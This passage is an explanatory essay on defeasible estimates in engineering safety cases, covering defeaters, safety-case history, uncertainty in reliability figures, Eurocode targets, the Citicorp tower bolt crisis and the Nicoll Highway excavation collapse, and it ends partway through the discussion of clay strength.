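# Defeasible estimates in engineering safety cases and lessons for AI assurance

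## What a defeasible estimate is and how safety cases use one

A defeasible estimate is a figure or rating that rests on reasons short of proof and that new information can overturn. Engineering depends on such estimates. Before anyone uses a new bridge or reactor, someone has to judge how likely it is to fail, and tests, calculations and past experience cannot settle the question completely. In many industries, the developer or operator presents this judgement in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

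The word "defeasible" came into philosophy from the law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed in 1949 that an agreement can meet the standard definition of a contract, yet a judge may still find that no contract exists because some exceptional circumstance defeats the claim. John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* contrasts this kind of reasoning with proof, where nobody can reject a valid conclusion without also rejecting a premise. Someone who has seen only white swans may conclude that all swans are white, then see a black swan in Australia and have to drop that conclusion, even though every earlier observation remains true.

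An estimate also differs from a measured frequency. Suppose the maker of a standby pump, which must start when a plant's main cooling fails, runs 3,000 test starts and counts three failures. The count is a record of past starts, and nothing learned later will change it unless someone miscounted. The maker then rates the pump at 1 failure in 1,000 demands. This rating is a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protective system fails when it is needed, and it applies to future starts in a plant that the test bench only resembles. To derive it from the count, the maker has to assume that test conditions match service conditions and that the pump will behave next year much as it did last year. Pollock argues that people could never learn a general presumption of stability from experience alone, because comparing observations made at different times already relies on it.

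### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

A defeater is a reason to withdraw or weaken a claim. Pollock distinguishes two kinds, and either could apply to the pump's rating. If the plant's owner runs 2,000 further starts and sees ten failures, or 1 in 200, that result is a rebutting defeater because it counts directly against the claim that the pump fails only once in 1,000 demands. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, an inspector might find that the maker tested the pump at room temperature, although it will have to start in a hot enclosure. That discovery gives no reason to think the pump is worse than its rating, and the pump might even start more readily when hot.

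After the ten failures, the owner has a better failure rate and should use it, but after the inspector's discovery, the owner has no failure rate to use until someone repeats the tests at the right temperature. Simply doubling the old rate "to be safe" would be guessing.

A defeater can itself be defeated. If the inspector misread the log, and the tests did take place in the heat, the original rating regains its support. Pollock also considers two equally reliable witnesses, one who says it is raining outside and one who denies it, and concludes that a person with no other evidence should believe neither. Engineers can seldom stop at believing neither when two good test programmes disagree, because the plant has to run or stay shut in the meantime.

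### Where safety cases came from

The early model for safety cases came from British nuclear licensing. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) traces the practice to the years after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 then made a licence compulsory, and *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) notes that a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. A change in regulatory thinking brought the idea to other industries. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals instead of prescribing solutions. Chemical disasters at Flixborough in England in 1974 and at Seveso in Italy in 1976 led to a European directive, and from 1984 British manufacturers with dangerous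 substances on site had to write a safety report.

The offshore oil industry was still outside this system in July 1988, when the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea exploded and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. The resulting regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforced them. Rail operators came under a similar regime, and British defence standards began to require safety cases too.

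Under these regimes the operator writes the case and an independent regulator challenges it. Wilkinson explains that once the regulator accepts an offshore case, it is an offence to run the installation other than as the case describes. He thinks most of the benefit comes from writing the case. While preparing its case, one operator discovered long stretches of pressure pipework with no emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing the problem. Rushby reports that reportable offshore accidents in Britain fell by more than 75% within a decade of the change, though a before-and-after comparison in a single industry cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes after Piper Alpha. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, citing earlier research, that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work. Most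 practitioners consider them effective, but critics say they can give false assurance because an adequate case is very hard to write and just as hard to review.

### Claims, argument and evidence

The first nuclear safety cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor design that gave computers a larger role, including emergency shutdown. Engineers could not see how to fit a computer into the narrative, so, Rushby writes, they began to require an explicit argument connecting the evidence to the safety goals. Most of these arguments were still hard to pick out from the surrounding prose. During the 1990s, practitioners started to lay them out as trees, drawing partly on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who had built on Hart's remarks about contracts.

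The top-level claim, at the top of the tree, is the conclusion that the whole case is meant to support. The argument breaks it into smaller and smaller claims until each rests on evidence such as a test record, an inspection or a calculation. For the pump, the top-level claim might be that emergency cooling fails on no more than 1 demand in 500. The argument could support this by claiming that the pump fails to start on no more than 1 demand in 1,000 and that its power supply fails on no more than 1 in 1,000. The chance that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of the two chances, so the top-level claim follows if the cooling has no other way to fail. The maker's 3,000 test starts support the claim about the pump.

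Adding the two chances is a deductive step, so anyone who accepts the claims and the proviso must accept the result. The step from the test starts to the pump's rating is defeasible, and the inspector's discovery about the temperature undermines it. Rushby would like every safety case to use deduction in the upper part of the tree and confine all doubt to the steps from evidence to claims. He calls the proposal radical and is unsure whether it is feasible. He wants it because no agreed method exists for judging how good a merely suggestive argument is, and reviewers tend to look for whatever confirms a case they already favour.

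He recommends countering that tendency by treating defeaters much as engineers treat hazards. A reviewer goes through the argument step by step, proposes plausible ways in which each step could fail, and checks whether the step holds up. Some defeaters will remain. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) summarises the Assurance 2.0 method, which requires the people responsible to either refute each defeater or accept it openly. A residual doubt is a defeater that nobody has removed, but whose risk someone has assessed and accepted.

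### Chance in the world and confidence in the claim

Even someone who knew the pump's failure rate exactly could not say whether it would start tomorrow, because of variation in the world itself, which is called aleatory uncertainty. In practice nobody knows the rate exactly, and this ignorance, which more knowledge could reduce, is called epistemic uncertainty. Further tests will narrow the range of rates that an engineer can reasonably believe in, but making the pump more likely to start requires a better pump.

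Software engineers resisted this distinction for years. Some argued that a program's "reliability" was meaningless, because a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, answer that chance enters through the inputs, because nobody knows beforehand which ones will cause a failure or when they will occur. They count this uncertainty as aleatory, while uncertainty about whether the assessors have the right figure for it is epistemic.

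A safety case can therefore contain two numbers that look alike. The claim "the pump fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000" puts an upper limit on the probability of failure. If an engineer is 95% sure of that claim, the 95% is the engineer's confidence, or degree of belief, that the claim is true, not a measure of how often pumps fail.

Even when an assessor's best guess is good, low confidence can make the expected failure probability unacceptably high. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) showed this using the safety integrity levels of an international standard, IEC 61508, which sorts safety functions into bands by how often they fail. Level 2 covers failure probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. They modelled an assessor whose single most likely value was always 3 in 1,000, and varied only how widely the assessor's belief was spread around it. The average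 was 4 in 1,000 with a narrow spread but 10 in 1,000 with a wide one, which is the boundary with level 1. Once confidence in level 2 or better fell below about 67%, the average was outside the level 2 band. Doubt raises the average because the true probability can be at most 3 in 1,000 below the most likely value but much further above it. The average matters for a decision because it equals the assessor's overall probability that the safety function will fail the next time it is needed.

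Bloomfield and colleagues gave 12 experts a description of a real type of safety system. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The rest were about 90% confident that it belonged in level 2 or better, but the average of their beliefs fell on the boundary between levels 1 and 2. Twelve people judging one system are weak evidence about experts in general, but the result makes the model's lopsided shape more plausible. British safety law already requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted a companion rule requiring assessors to be as confident as reasonably practicable, but by 2011 no regulator had formally adopted it.

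### How doubt about an argument limits the risk it can support

Very small probabilities suffer most from this kind of doubt. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that an expert who calculates the chance of a catastrophe has really calculated it on the condition that the argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". The overall probability is then

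P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. Suppose that a model puts the risk of an accident at one in a million, that there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and that the risk in that event is one in 1,000. The sound-model term contributes 0.99 in a million and the wrong-model term contributes 10 in a million, so the total is about 11 in a million. Refining the model until it yields one in a billion would only bring the total down to about 10 in a million. Halving the chance that the model is wrong would bring it down to about 6.

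Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower bound on how often papers are flawed, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also distinguish three ways an argument can fail. First, the background theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it. Second, the model may leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test neglected the contribution of lithium-7, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Third, the calculation may contain a slip, which is more likely when the calculation is long. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, used an argument of about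 30 steps to put the yearly risk of one kind of planetary disaster below 2 in a billion. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the argument was meant to establish.

That accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. The analysts had taken the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural bombardment as evidence of safety, but observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even in a universe where most planets had been destroyed. This flaw undercut the old estimate without rebutting it. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and reached a tighter upper bound on the risk, under one in a trillion per year.

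P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, is the hardest term to estimate because usually nobody has studied that case. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so its failure does not mean that disaster is likely. Extra uncertainty might as easily lower a risk estimate of 10% as raise it, but it tends to raise an estimate of one in a billion because almost any other value is higher. No argument can remove the doubt about itself, but a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces that doubt, since both would then have to fail.

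Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply the same arithmetic to newly certified systems such as aircraft. Regulators may accept a claim of one catastrophic failure in a billion flights. If they are 99% confident in that claim, and sure that the true figure is no worse than 1 in 1,000, they can conclude only that the risk on the next flight is at most about 1 in 100,000. Bishop and his colleagues call this doubt an "elephant in the room", because regulators take sensible precautions against it, such as monitoring early operation, but the published figures leave it out.

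Sometimes an assessor cannot defend any limit on how bad things are if the claim is false. Let x be the doubt that the failure probability is below y. With probability 1 − x the system fails on at most a fraction y of demands, and with probability x it might, for all the assessor can show, fail every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy

For the pump, 95% confidence in 1 failure per 1,000 demands gives x = 0.05 and y = 0.001, so the bound is about 0.051, or 1 in 20. The doubt x and the claim y are interchangeable in the formula, so neither can exceed the figure that the assessor wants to defend. Safety cases often argue for 1 failure in 10,000 demands and then claim only 1 in 1,000 to be on the safe side. Bloomfield and colleagues show that, in the worst case, this is justified only if the assessor is 99.91% confident in the stronger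 figure.

Few real experts would claim to be that confident, and Bishop and colleagues concede in their 2011 paper that the bound is too severe to be much use in practice by itself. It assumes that if the claim is false, the system fails on every demand, which a handful of successful demands is enough to refute. An assessor who is 99% confident in 5 failures per 10,000 demands starts with a bound of about 105 per 10,000. After 50 demands without a failure, the bound falls to 5.7 per 10,000, provided that those demands were representative of real use and that any failure would have been detected.

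Three questions are useful for examining a defeasible estimate. Did its makers state only a figure, or did they also give the conditions under which it holds and their confidence in it? Did others challenge the figure itself or the evidence for it? Did anyone revise the estimate by changing the number, the argument or the system, and how long did that take?

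## Structural design codes and the Citicorp tower

Most buildings have no safety case of their own. A structural engineer shows that a beam is strong enough by following a design code, which is based on estimates of how far loads and strengths might stray from their expected values. The same defeasible estimates therefore apply to thousands of structures, and the engineers who follow the code seldom see the probabilities behind its rules.

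In Europe, EN 1990 sets out the basis of design for all the standards known as the Eurocodes. Its first edition appeared in 2002. *EN 1990 Eurocode* (Formichi, 2025) presents a second generation, with one part for new structures and another for existing ones. The current text of the first part is the 2023 edition as amended in 2026, according to BSI's *EN 1990-1* (2026). Britain will withdraw the unamended version in March 2028.

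### From uncertain loads to a rule

A designer cannot know exactly how strong a beam will be or how heavily people will load it, so the designer starts from characteristic values, which are cautious figures with a stated chance of being wrong. For strength, this is usually the value that 95% of specimens would exceed. To add a margin, the designer multiplies each load by a partial factor and divides the strength by another. The factors are called "partial" because each covers one source of uncertainty, whereas older codes often used a single overall safety factor.

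The first edition of *EN 1990* (BSI, 2002) recommends multiplying permanent loads, such as the structure's own weight, by 1.35 and variable loads, such as people, snow and wind, by 1.50. If a beam's own weight produces 60 units of bending and the people on it produce 40, the designer must provide for 1.35 × 60 + 1.50 × 40 = 141 units. A permanent load that helps the structure, for instance by holding it down against wind uplift, gets a factor of only 1.00. A helpful variable load is left out of the calculation because it may be absent when it is needed. Each country may substitute its own factors.

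This method is called semi-probabilistic because the probabilities are built into the factors. ISO's *General principles on reliability for structures* (ISO 2394) also covers two more demanding methods. In reliability-based design, the engineer calculates a failure probability and compares it with a target. Risk-informed design also weighs the costs and consequences of failure. *prEN 1990 Eurocode* (2020), a second-generation draft from the European standards body CEN, reserves reliability-based design for unusual cases, such as new materials, and for the national bodies that set the partial factors.

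### The reliability index

Those bodies need a measure of how much margin a design has. The usual one is the reliability index, written β, which is the distance between average strength and average load, measured in standard deviations of their difference. If the strength R and the load effect E (the bending or force that the load produces in the beam) vary independently, then

β = (mean of R − mean of E) / √(σR² + σE²)

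where σR and σE are their standard deviations.

An example beam has an average strength of 320, with a standard deviation of 32. The largest load effect on it over 50 years averages 160, with a standard deviation of 27. The margin between strength and load effect therefore averages 160, with a standard deviation of √(32² + 27²), or about 41.9. Dividing the average margin by its standard deviation gives an index of about 3.8. If strength and load effect are both normally distributed, the probability that the load effect exceeds the strength is about 7 in 100,000.

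EN 1990 has higher recommended indices for structures whose failure would do more harm:

| Consequences of failure | Examples | Index for 1 year | Index for 50 years | Approximate failure probability over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Grandstands, concert halls | 5.2 | 4.3 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Medium | Homes, offices | 4.7 | 3.8 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | Farm stores, greenhouses | 4.2 | 3.3 | 1 in 1,000 |

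The beam would just meet the 50-year target for an office. The one-year and 50-year columns agree only if failure in one year is independent of failure in the next. CEN notes that this holds best where wind dominates, since each year brings new storms. A beam that was weak when it left the factory stays weak, so its chances of failure in different years are not independent.

### How much depends on the tails

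Suppose the standard deviation of the beam's strength is 48 instead of 32. The average beam is as strong as before, but the index falls to 2.9 and the failure probability rises to about 2 in 1,000, roughly 27 times higher. Few people would notice the difference in spread from a handful of test specimens.

The failure probability also depends on the shape of the load distribution. With the original four numbers, it rises from 7 in 100,000 to about 90 in 100,000 if the load follows a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one. Engineers often use the Gumbel distribution for the largest load in a period, and its upper tail is longer than the normal distribution's. Most of the difference here comes from very high loads, for which records are scarcest. A note in the 2002 edition of EN 1990 explains that its targets were evaluated with normal distributions for variable loads for simplicity, and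 that extreme value distributions, such as the Gumbel, would have been more appropriate.

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of specialists, tells analysts to use standardised types of distribution except in special situations, in the *Reliability* chapter of its Probabilistic Model Code. Two engineers who follow this convention should get similar answers for the same beam, but their agreement is no evidence that the tail of the distribution is right.

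### Where the targets and factors come from

According to EN 1990, most partial factors came from calibration to a long experience of building, although a committee could in principle derive them all from measurements. To calibrate this way, code writers calculate the reliability index of structures that people already regard as safe enough and choose new factors that reproduce it. In the United States, Bruce Ellingwood and colleagues proposed probability-based load criteria for the national loading standard, A58, in a 1980 report for the National Bureau of Standards.

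A committee can convert a target index, β, into partial factors. EN 1990's simplified method sets the design strength 0.8β standard deviations below its average and the design load effect 0.7β standard deviations above its average. For the beam and a target of 3.8, the design strength is 320 − 0.8 × 3.8 × 32, or about 223, and the design load effect is 160 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 27, or about 232. The strength that 95% of such beams exceed is 267, so the partial factor for strength is 267 / 223, or about 1.2. The beam fails this check because 223 is less than 232, even though its calculated index meets the target. The weights 0.8 and 0.7 have to work for a wide range of structures, so they are slightly cautious for this one.

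The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) set its targets by comparing the cost of extra safety with the losses it would prevent. For an office or apartment block where extra safety has a normal cost, JCSS's *Target Reliability* gives a yearly reliability index of 4.2, which means a yearly failure probability of about 1 in 100,000. The target index drops to 3.3 where extra safety is expensive and rises to 4.4 where it is cheap. JCSS also accepts a lower target for existing structures, because strengthening a finished building usually costs more than designing a stronger one.

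EN 1990's yearly target for an office is 4.7, or about a 1 in a million chance of failure, which differs from the JCSS target for the same kind of building by a factor of ten. Part of the gap may be due to scope, since the JCSS figures apply to a whole structural system or its dominant way of failing, while EN 1990's apply to single members. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) describes the European discussion of targets and factors as ongoing.

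### Notional probabilities and human error

A further note in EN 1990 describes the failure probability and its index as "only notional values" that do not necessarily represent actual failure rates. They are used to calibrate codes and compare the reliability of structures. The disclaimer is there mainly because the calculation leaves out human error. It covers a beam that turns out weaker than average, but not one that the designer sized for the wrong load.

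Studies of real failures suggest that this is a large omission. In an influential 1976 study of about 800 construction failures, Miroslav Matousek and Jörg Schneider attributed most of the damage to human error. *Analysis of subjective assessments of structural failures* rated 23 major accidents against a list of possible causes and also found human error dominant, though the ratings were a matter of judgement. Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023) reviewed 216 publications in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* and reported that many studies attribute 60% to 90% of structural failures to human error.

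That range is the share of failures that involve a mistake, so it does not give the chance that a particular building contains a serious one. If partial factors prevented every failure caused by bad luck, every remaining failure would involve a mistake, and the share would be 100% however rare mistakes were. Ren and colleagues argue that investigators in construction tend to stop once they have found a "design error" or "construction error", without asking why the mistake made sense to the person who made it. A tight budget for checking drawings may explain the mistake better than an individual engineer's carelessness does.

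Even rare mistakes can outweigh the calculated risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 design in 100 contains a serious error and that such an error gives a 5% chance of collapse over 50 years. The formula that Ord and colleagues used for flawed arguments then gives the beam a total risk of about 57 in 100,000, of which the code's calculation accounts for only 7. A stronger beam with a calculated risk of 1 in 100,000 would reduce the total only to about 51.

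EN 1990 therefore relies on checking to deal with mistakes. For the highest class of structure, an organisation other than the designer's should check the calculations and drawings. For the middle class, which includes ordinary offices, the checkers may be other people in the designer's organisation, and for the lowest class designers may check their own work. The standard also allows load factors to be increased by 10% for the highest class, but according to a note, extra checking is normally preferable.

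Researchers have also tried to include human error in the calculation. Ren and colleagues recount that Rüdiger Rackwitz treated errors as extra random variation in the existing model. Bosshard objected that an error can change how the structure behaves, not just the numbers that describe it. Andrzej Nowak therefore allowed for errors that add a new way of failing. These are much harder to model because someone has to think of the new way of failing first.

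Defenders of the notional number can argue that it is still worth having because a committee has to set factors for steel, concrete and timber somehow. Without a common scale, one material could end up with a far larger margin than another for no good reason. Leaving out human error need not distort a comparison between two designs that are equally exposed to it. CEN accordingly tells engineers to compare a new design with a similar one that the code already covers, using similar probabilistic models for both.

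Ellingwood, however, warned that ignoring errors probably leads to an overly optimistic view of safety. D. E. Allen thought safety factors were largely ineffective against most failures caused by errors. An owner may also mistake a figure like 7 in 100,000 for a forecast and spend money on more steel when an independent check would do more good.

The case for the notional number is convincing for familiar structures, because designers make much the same mistakes on every job, so comparisons between structures stay fair. It is weaker for an original design, because nobody has yet learned what designers usually get wrong with that kind of structure.

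### The Citicorp tower and its bolts

*The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), a *New Yorker* article based largely on interviews with the structural engineer, William LeMessurier, gave the first public account of what went wrong with the Citicorp tower in Manhattan. A church owned one corner of the site and agreed to let the bank build above it. LeMessurier therefore put the 59-storey tower on four nine-storey columns, one at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. Behind the façade, 48 diagonal braces arranged in chevrons carried the wind forces to these columns. The steel frame was unusually light, so LeMessurier added a tuned mass damper, a 410-ton concrete block on springs near the top, to reduce swaying for the tenants' comfort.

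LeMessurier had specified welded joints for the braces. In August 1974 his New York office accepted a proposal from the steel contractor, Bethlehem Steel, to use bolts, which were cheaper and normally just as safe. He later said nobody had told him. The builders finished the tower in 1977, and he learned of the change in May 1978, when he asked about the welds while planning two other towers.

In June a student telephoned to ask about the position of the columns. LeMessurier explained that their position helped them resist diagonal winds, which strike two faces at once. He then decided to work through the problem for his Harvard class. The New York building code required calculations only for winds perpendicular to a face, and he had done those. He found that a diagonal wind increased the force in half of the braces by 40%.

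The student's identity remains uncertain. Diane Hartley, an engineering student at Princeton, discussed the tower with an engineer at the firm. Lee DeCarolis, an architecture student in New Jersey, has written that he spoke to LeMessurier himself. According to a CNN story on the website of KVIA, a Texas television station, inconsistencies in LeMessurier's recollections may make the matter impossible to settle.

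The 40% increase would have done little harm to welded joints, but it raised the load on the bolts by 160%. This is because a joint has to resist only the difference between the wind's pull and the weight pressing the joint together. Suppose the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses with 75, so the bolts must hold 25. If the wind's pull rises by 40% to 140, the weight is still 75 and the bolts must hold 65, which is 160% more.

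Separate partial factors guard against this trap. A designer using EN 1990's factors would multiply the wind load by 1.50 and the helpful weight by 1.00, then size the bolts for 150 − 75 = 75, which is also enough for the diagonal wind. A different American rule in the 1970s served a similar purpose by requiring a safety margin for joints in columns. LeMessurier discovered in July that his New York team had classified the braces as trusses, which were exempt from the margin. The team had also considered only perpendicular winds when choosing the bolts.

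### LeMessurier's estimate and the repairs

On 26 July LeMessurier took his calculations to Alan Davenport, who had tested models of the tower in a wind tunnel at the University of Western Ontario. Davenport's group told him that the increase could exceed 40% in a real storm, because the building would vibrate. LeMessurier then went through the tower joint by joint. The weakest joint was at the thirtieth floor, and its failure would bring down the whole building. Using New York weather records, he calculated a 1 in 16 chance each year of a storm strong enough to break it. With the damper running, the chance fell to 1 in 55, but the damper needed electricity, and a major storm might cut the power.

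This defeasible estimate was unusual because LeMessurier made it himself, against his own interest, within weeks of the student's call. He also made its conditions clear by giving one figure with the damper and one without. He treated the strength of the joint as known and only the storm as random, so his result is not directly comparable with the yearly probability behind EN 1990's index of 4.7. But the gap between 1 in 16 and about 1 in a million is far too wide for a difference in method to explain.

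LeMessurier considered keeping silent but told the architect, the insurers and, on 2 August, the bank. The insurers' lawyers brought in Leslie Robertson, a structural engineer who had worked on the World Trade Center. Robertson wanted the damper kept running but refused to count it as a safety device, because nobody had proved its value as one. The relevant figure was therefore 1 in 16, not 1 in 55.

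Welders repaired the tower by covering more than 200 bolted joints with steel plates two inches thick. They worked at night inside plywood enclosures so that tenants could use their offices by day. LeMessurier chose the order of the repairs and recalculated after each one how severe a storm the tower could survive. Weather forecasters reported four times a day, and the bank and the city prepared to evacuate the building and its neighbourhood. By 1 September, when Hurricane Ella was heading for New York, the welders had finished the most critical joints. LeMessurier told the bank that the tower, with its damper running, could withstand a storm with a yearly chance of 1 in 200. The hurricane turned out to sea. When the welders finished in October, he estimated that the tower could withstand a 1-in-700 storm without the damper.

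A yearly chance of 1 in 700 corresponds to a reliability index of about 3.0, well below EN 1990's 4.7, so the figure hardly supports Morgenstern's conclusion that the repairs made the tower one of the safest structures ever built. However, the tower may have been able to survive worse storms than the one in the estimate.

### Seventeen years of secrecy

LeMessurier told city officials the whole story on 8 August. The same day, the bank said in a press release that the engineers had recommended extra welding and had "assured us that there is no danger". Its spokesman attributed the work to new wind data. Davenport's laboratory had revised its wind speeds slightly upwards, and LeMessurier had offered this to the bank as a possible cover story. A newspaper strike began the next day, and the public learned nothing more until Morgenstern's article in 1995.

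The article made LeMessurier a model of professional ethics. Michael Greenburg's book *The Great Miscalculation* is less flattering, according to *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, a review in the construction magazine ENR. Greenburg found LeMessurier's private file on the affair and describes how LeMessurier helped hide the nature of the repairs. LeMessurier defended the secrecy as a way to avoid panic. A member of the partner firm in New York also disputed his account of the bolts and blamed LeMessurier's own firm for the change. The reviewer thinks the fragmented way the companies worked may be as much to blame as any individual.

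Secrecy also kept outside engineers from checking or criticizing the estimate of 1 in 16, and it kept the people who lived and worked near the tower from judging the risk for themselves. The wind-tunnel report stayed confidential long after the story became public.

### Did diagonal winds govern the design?

In *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* (2019), Park, Duthinh and two colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the belief that diagonal winds were the greater danger. They could not obtain the original wind-tunnel results, so they used Japanese measurements on a model of similar proportions, which had 500 pressure sensors each taking 1,000 readings a second. From these readings they calculated the forces at each instant in a computer model of a building like the Citicorp tower, with chevron braces and columns at the middle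 of each side.

Park and colleagues found that diagonal winds were less demanding than winds on a face, with forces in the four legs 20% to 30% lower. For the braces they examined, the ratio of demand to capacity, which must stay below 1, was between 0.72 and 0.82 in a face wind and about a quarter lower, between 0.53 and 0.61, in a diagonal wind. They cautioned that their model building had no sloping roof and stood in open terrain rather than among Manhattan's towers, and that they had chosen the sizes of its members themselves. They called for a re-examination of the case.

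Dat Duthinh, one of the four, later gained access to data from the 1975 wind-tunnel tests, which did include the surrounding buildings. Face winds produced the larger overturning forces in those tests too. In *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, he also offers an explanation for the alarm. In a 1995 lecture, LeMessurier showed a sketch that split a diagonal wind into two face winds, each at full strength, and added their effects. By this reasoning, the force in some braces doubles. But gusts make the two forces fluctuate, and their peaks seldom coincide, so adding the peaks exaggerates the total. Duthinh finds this simplification surprising because LeMessurier had consulted Davenport, who had developed methods for dealing with such randomness.

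He also notes that the current American loading standard requires engineers to combine only 75% of each face load when two act together. This is weaker support than it seems, because in LeMessurier's sketch, 75% of the load from each direction would still put one and a half times the face-wind force into the affected braces. The direct calculation by Park and colleagues is better evidence because it doesn't rely on a rule of thumb for combining the two winds.

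Duthinh drew the strongest conclusion in *Blown Away*, a 2019 NIST blog post. He wrote that if the tower was safe in face winds, it was also safe in diagonal winds, whether bolts or welds held the braces together, and that the strengthening was unnecessary. His conclusion depends on the tower having been safe in face winds, but the New York team had left out the safety margin for the joints by classifying the braces as trusses, which weakened the joints whatever the wind's direction. The NIST work rebuts the claim that diagonal winds were worse. It only undercuts the estimate of 1 in 16, because the researchers did not calculate a new probability of collapse for the bolts that Bethlehem had installed.

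The new analysis also does not make the repairs a mistake. Computers in 1978 could not calculate the forces in every member from moment to moment, so LeMessurier had no such analysis. Even if he had given his alarming result only a one in ten chance of being right, the risk of collapse would have been at least 1 in 160 a year. The skyscraper was occupied, and it was the height of the hurricane season.

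## The observational method and the Nicoll Highway collapse

LeMessurier learned that his design was in doubt only after the tower was finished. Engineers who work in the ground expect surprises, because a few boreholes cannot show everything about the soil between them. Some therefore use the observational method, which means planning from the outset to correct the design as digging shows how the soil behaves. *What is the observational method?*, an explainer from Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers, notes that people often mistake the method for a reaction to unforeseen events. Engineers can also use it deliberately, to avoid paying for strength that the ground turns out not to require.

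### Peck's procedure

The American engineer Ralph Peck set out the observational method in his 1969 Rankine Lecture. The engineer first investigates the site well enough to know the general pattern and properties of the ground, then judges the most probable conditions and the worst conceivable departures from them. The engineer bases the design on the most probable conditions, which makes it cheaper than a design for the worst case. Next, the engineer chooses what to measure during construction and calculates the values expected under both the probable conditions and the worst conditions that the site data allow. Before work starts, the engineer also chooses a response to every foreseeable significant deviation. The builders then dig and take the measurements, which the engineer uses to decide whether to change the design.

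Suppose that a wall is to hold back the soil around a deep basement, with steel struts across the hole to keep the two sides apart. The engineer expects the wall to move inwards by 60 mm, or by 120 mm in the worst conditions, and calculates that the struts can tolerate 100 mm. The planned response to excessive movement is an extra row of struts. The engineer must now fix a trigger level, a measured value at which the builders have to carry out the planned action. It has to leave them enough time:

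trigger level ≤ limit − rate of movement × (time between readings + time to act)

If the wall moves 5 mm a day, and if the builders read the instruments every two days and need three days to install the extra struts, the trigger can be no higher than 100 − 5 × (2 + 3) = 75 mm. At 10 mm a day, it could be no higher than 50 mm, which is less than the wall is expected to move even if all goes well. The engineer would then need more frequent readings, struts ready on site or a different design.

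Peck warned that engineers must not use the method if they cannot change the design during construction. He also required them to have a workable plan for the worst conditions, however improbable. Without one, they must design for those conditions from the start and give up the savings.

The 2004 edition of Eurocode 7, the European standard for geotechnical design, set similar conditions. Before construction, designers must set acceptable limits of behaviour and show that the structure has an acceptable probability of staying within them. They must also prepare contingency actions and a monitoring plan that would reveal a breach early enough for those actions to succeed. The instruments and the analysis of their readings must be fast relative to how quickly conditions could worsen. If the structure exceeds a limit, the builders must carry out the planned actions.

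These conditions rule out some projects. In a review of Peck's method, Powderham and O'Brien call the deflection of a retaining wall a common critical observation, because engineers can measure it simply and reliably. They say engineers could not reliably obtain the critical observations for the design of Terminal 5 at London's Heathrow Airport.

### The excavation in Singapore

In 2004 a joint venture of Nishimatsu and Lum Chang was digging a trench beside Singapore's Nicoll Highway for a new underground railway line. The client was the Land Transport Authority (LTA). The trench was planned to be 33 metres deep, which made it the country's deepest excavation in marine clay, according to the Committee of Inquiry's interim report, *The Incident at the MRT Circle Line Worksite* (2004). Concrete walls held back the soil on both sides. Steel struts braced the walls, pressing against horizontal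 beams called walers that spread the force along the wall. The builders had also injected cement grout into the clay to form two slabs, which propped the walls apart below the bottom of the trench.

At about 3.30 pm on 20 April, when the trench was about 30 metres deep, the walls and struts gave way along 110 metres. Part of the highway fell in and four people died. Drivers escaped, partly because traffic lights up the road had only just turned green, according to a report in the trade magazine *Tunnels and Tunnelling* of a discussion of the collapse by experts for the two sides.

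The government released the committee's conclusions in May 2005. The Singapore Government's *Committee of Inquiry Concludes String of Critical Design Errors Caused Collapse* (2005) identifies two critical errors, one in the design of the wall and one in the connections between struts and walers.

### The soil model and the strut connections

The error in the wall's design came from how the designers' computer program calculated the strength of the clay. Water cannot drain out of clay quickly during an excavation. When soft clay deforms, its grains tend to pack more closely, but the trapped water prevents this and takes over part of the load. The grains then press on one another less firmly, which weakens the clay.

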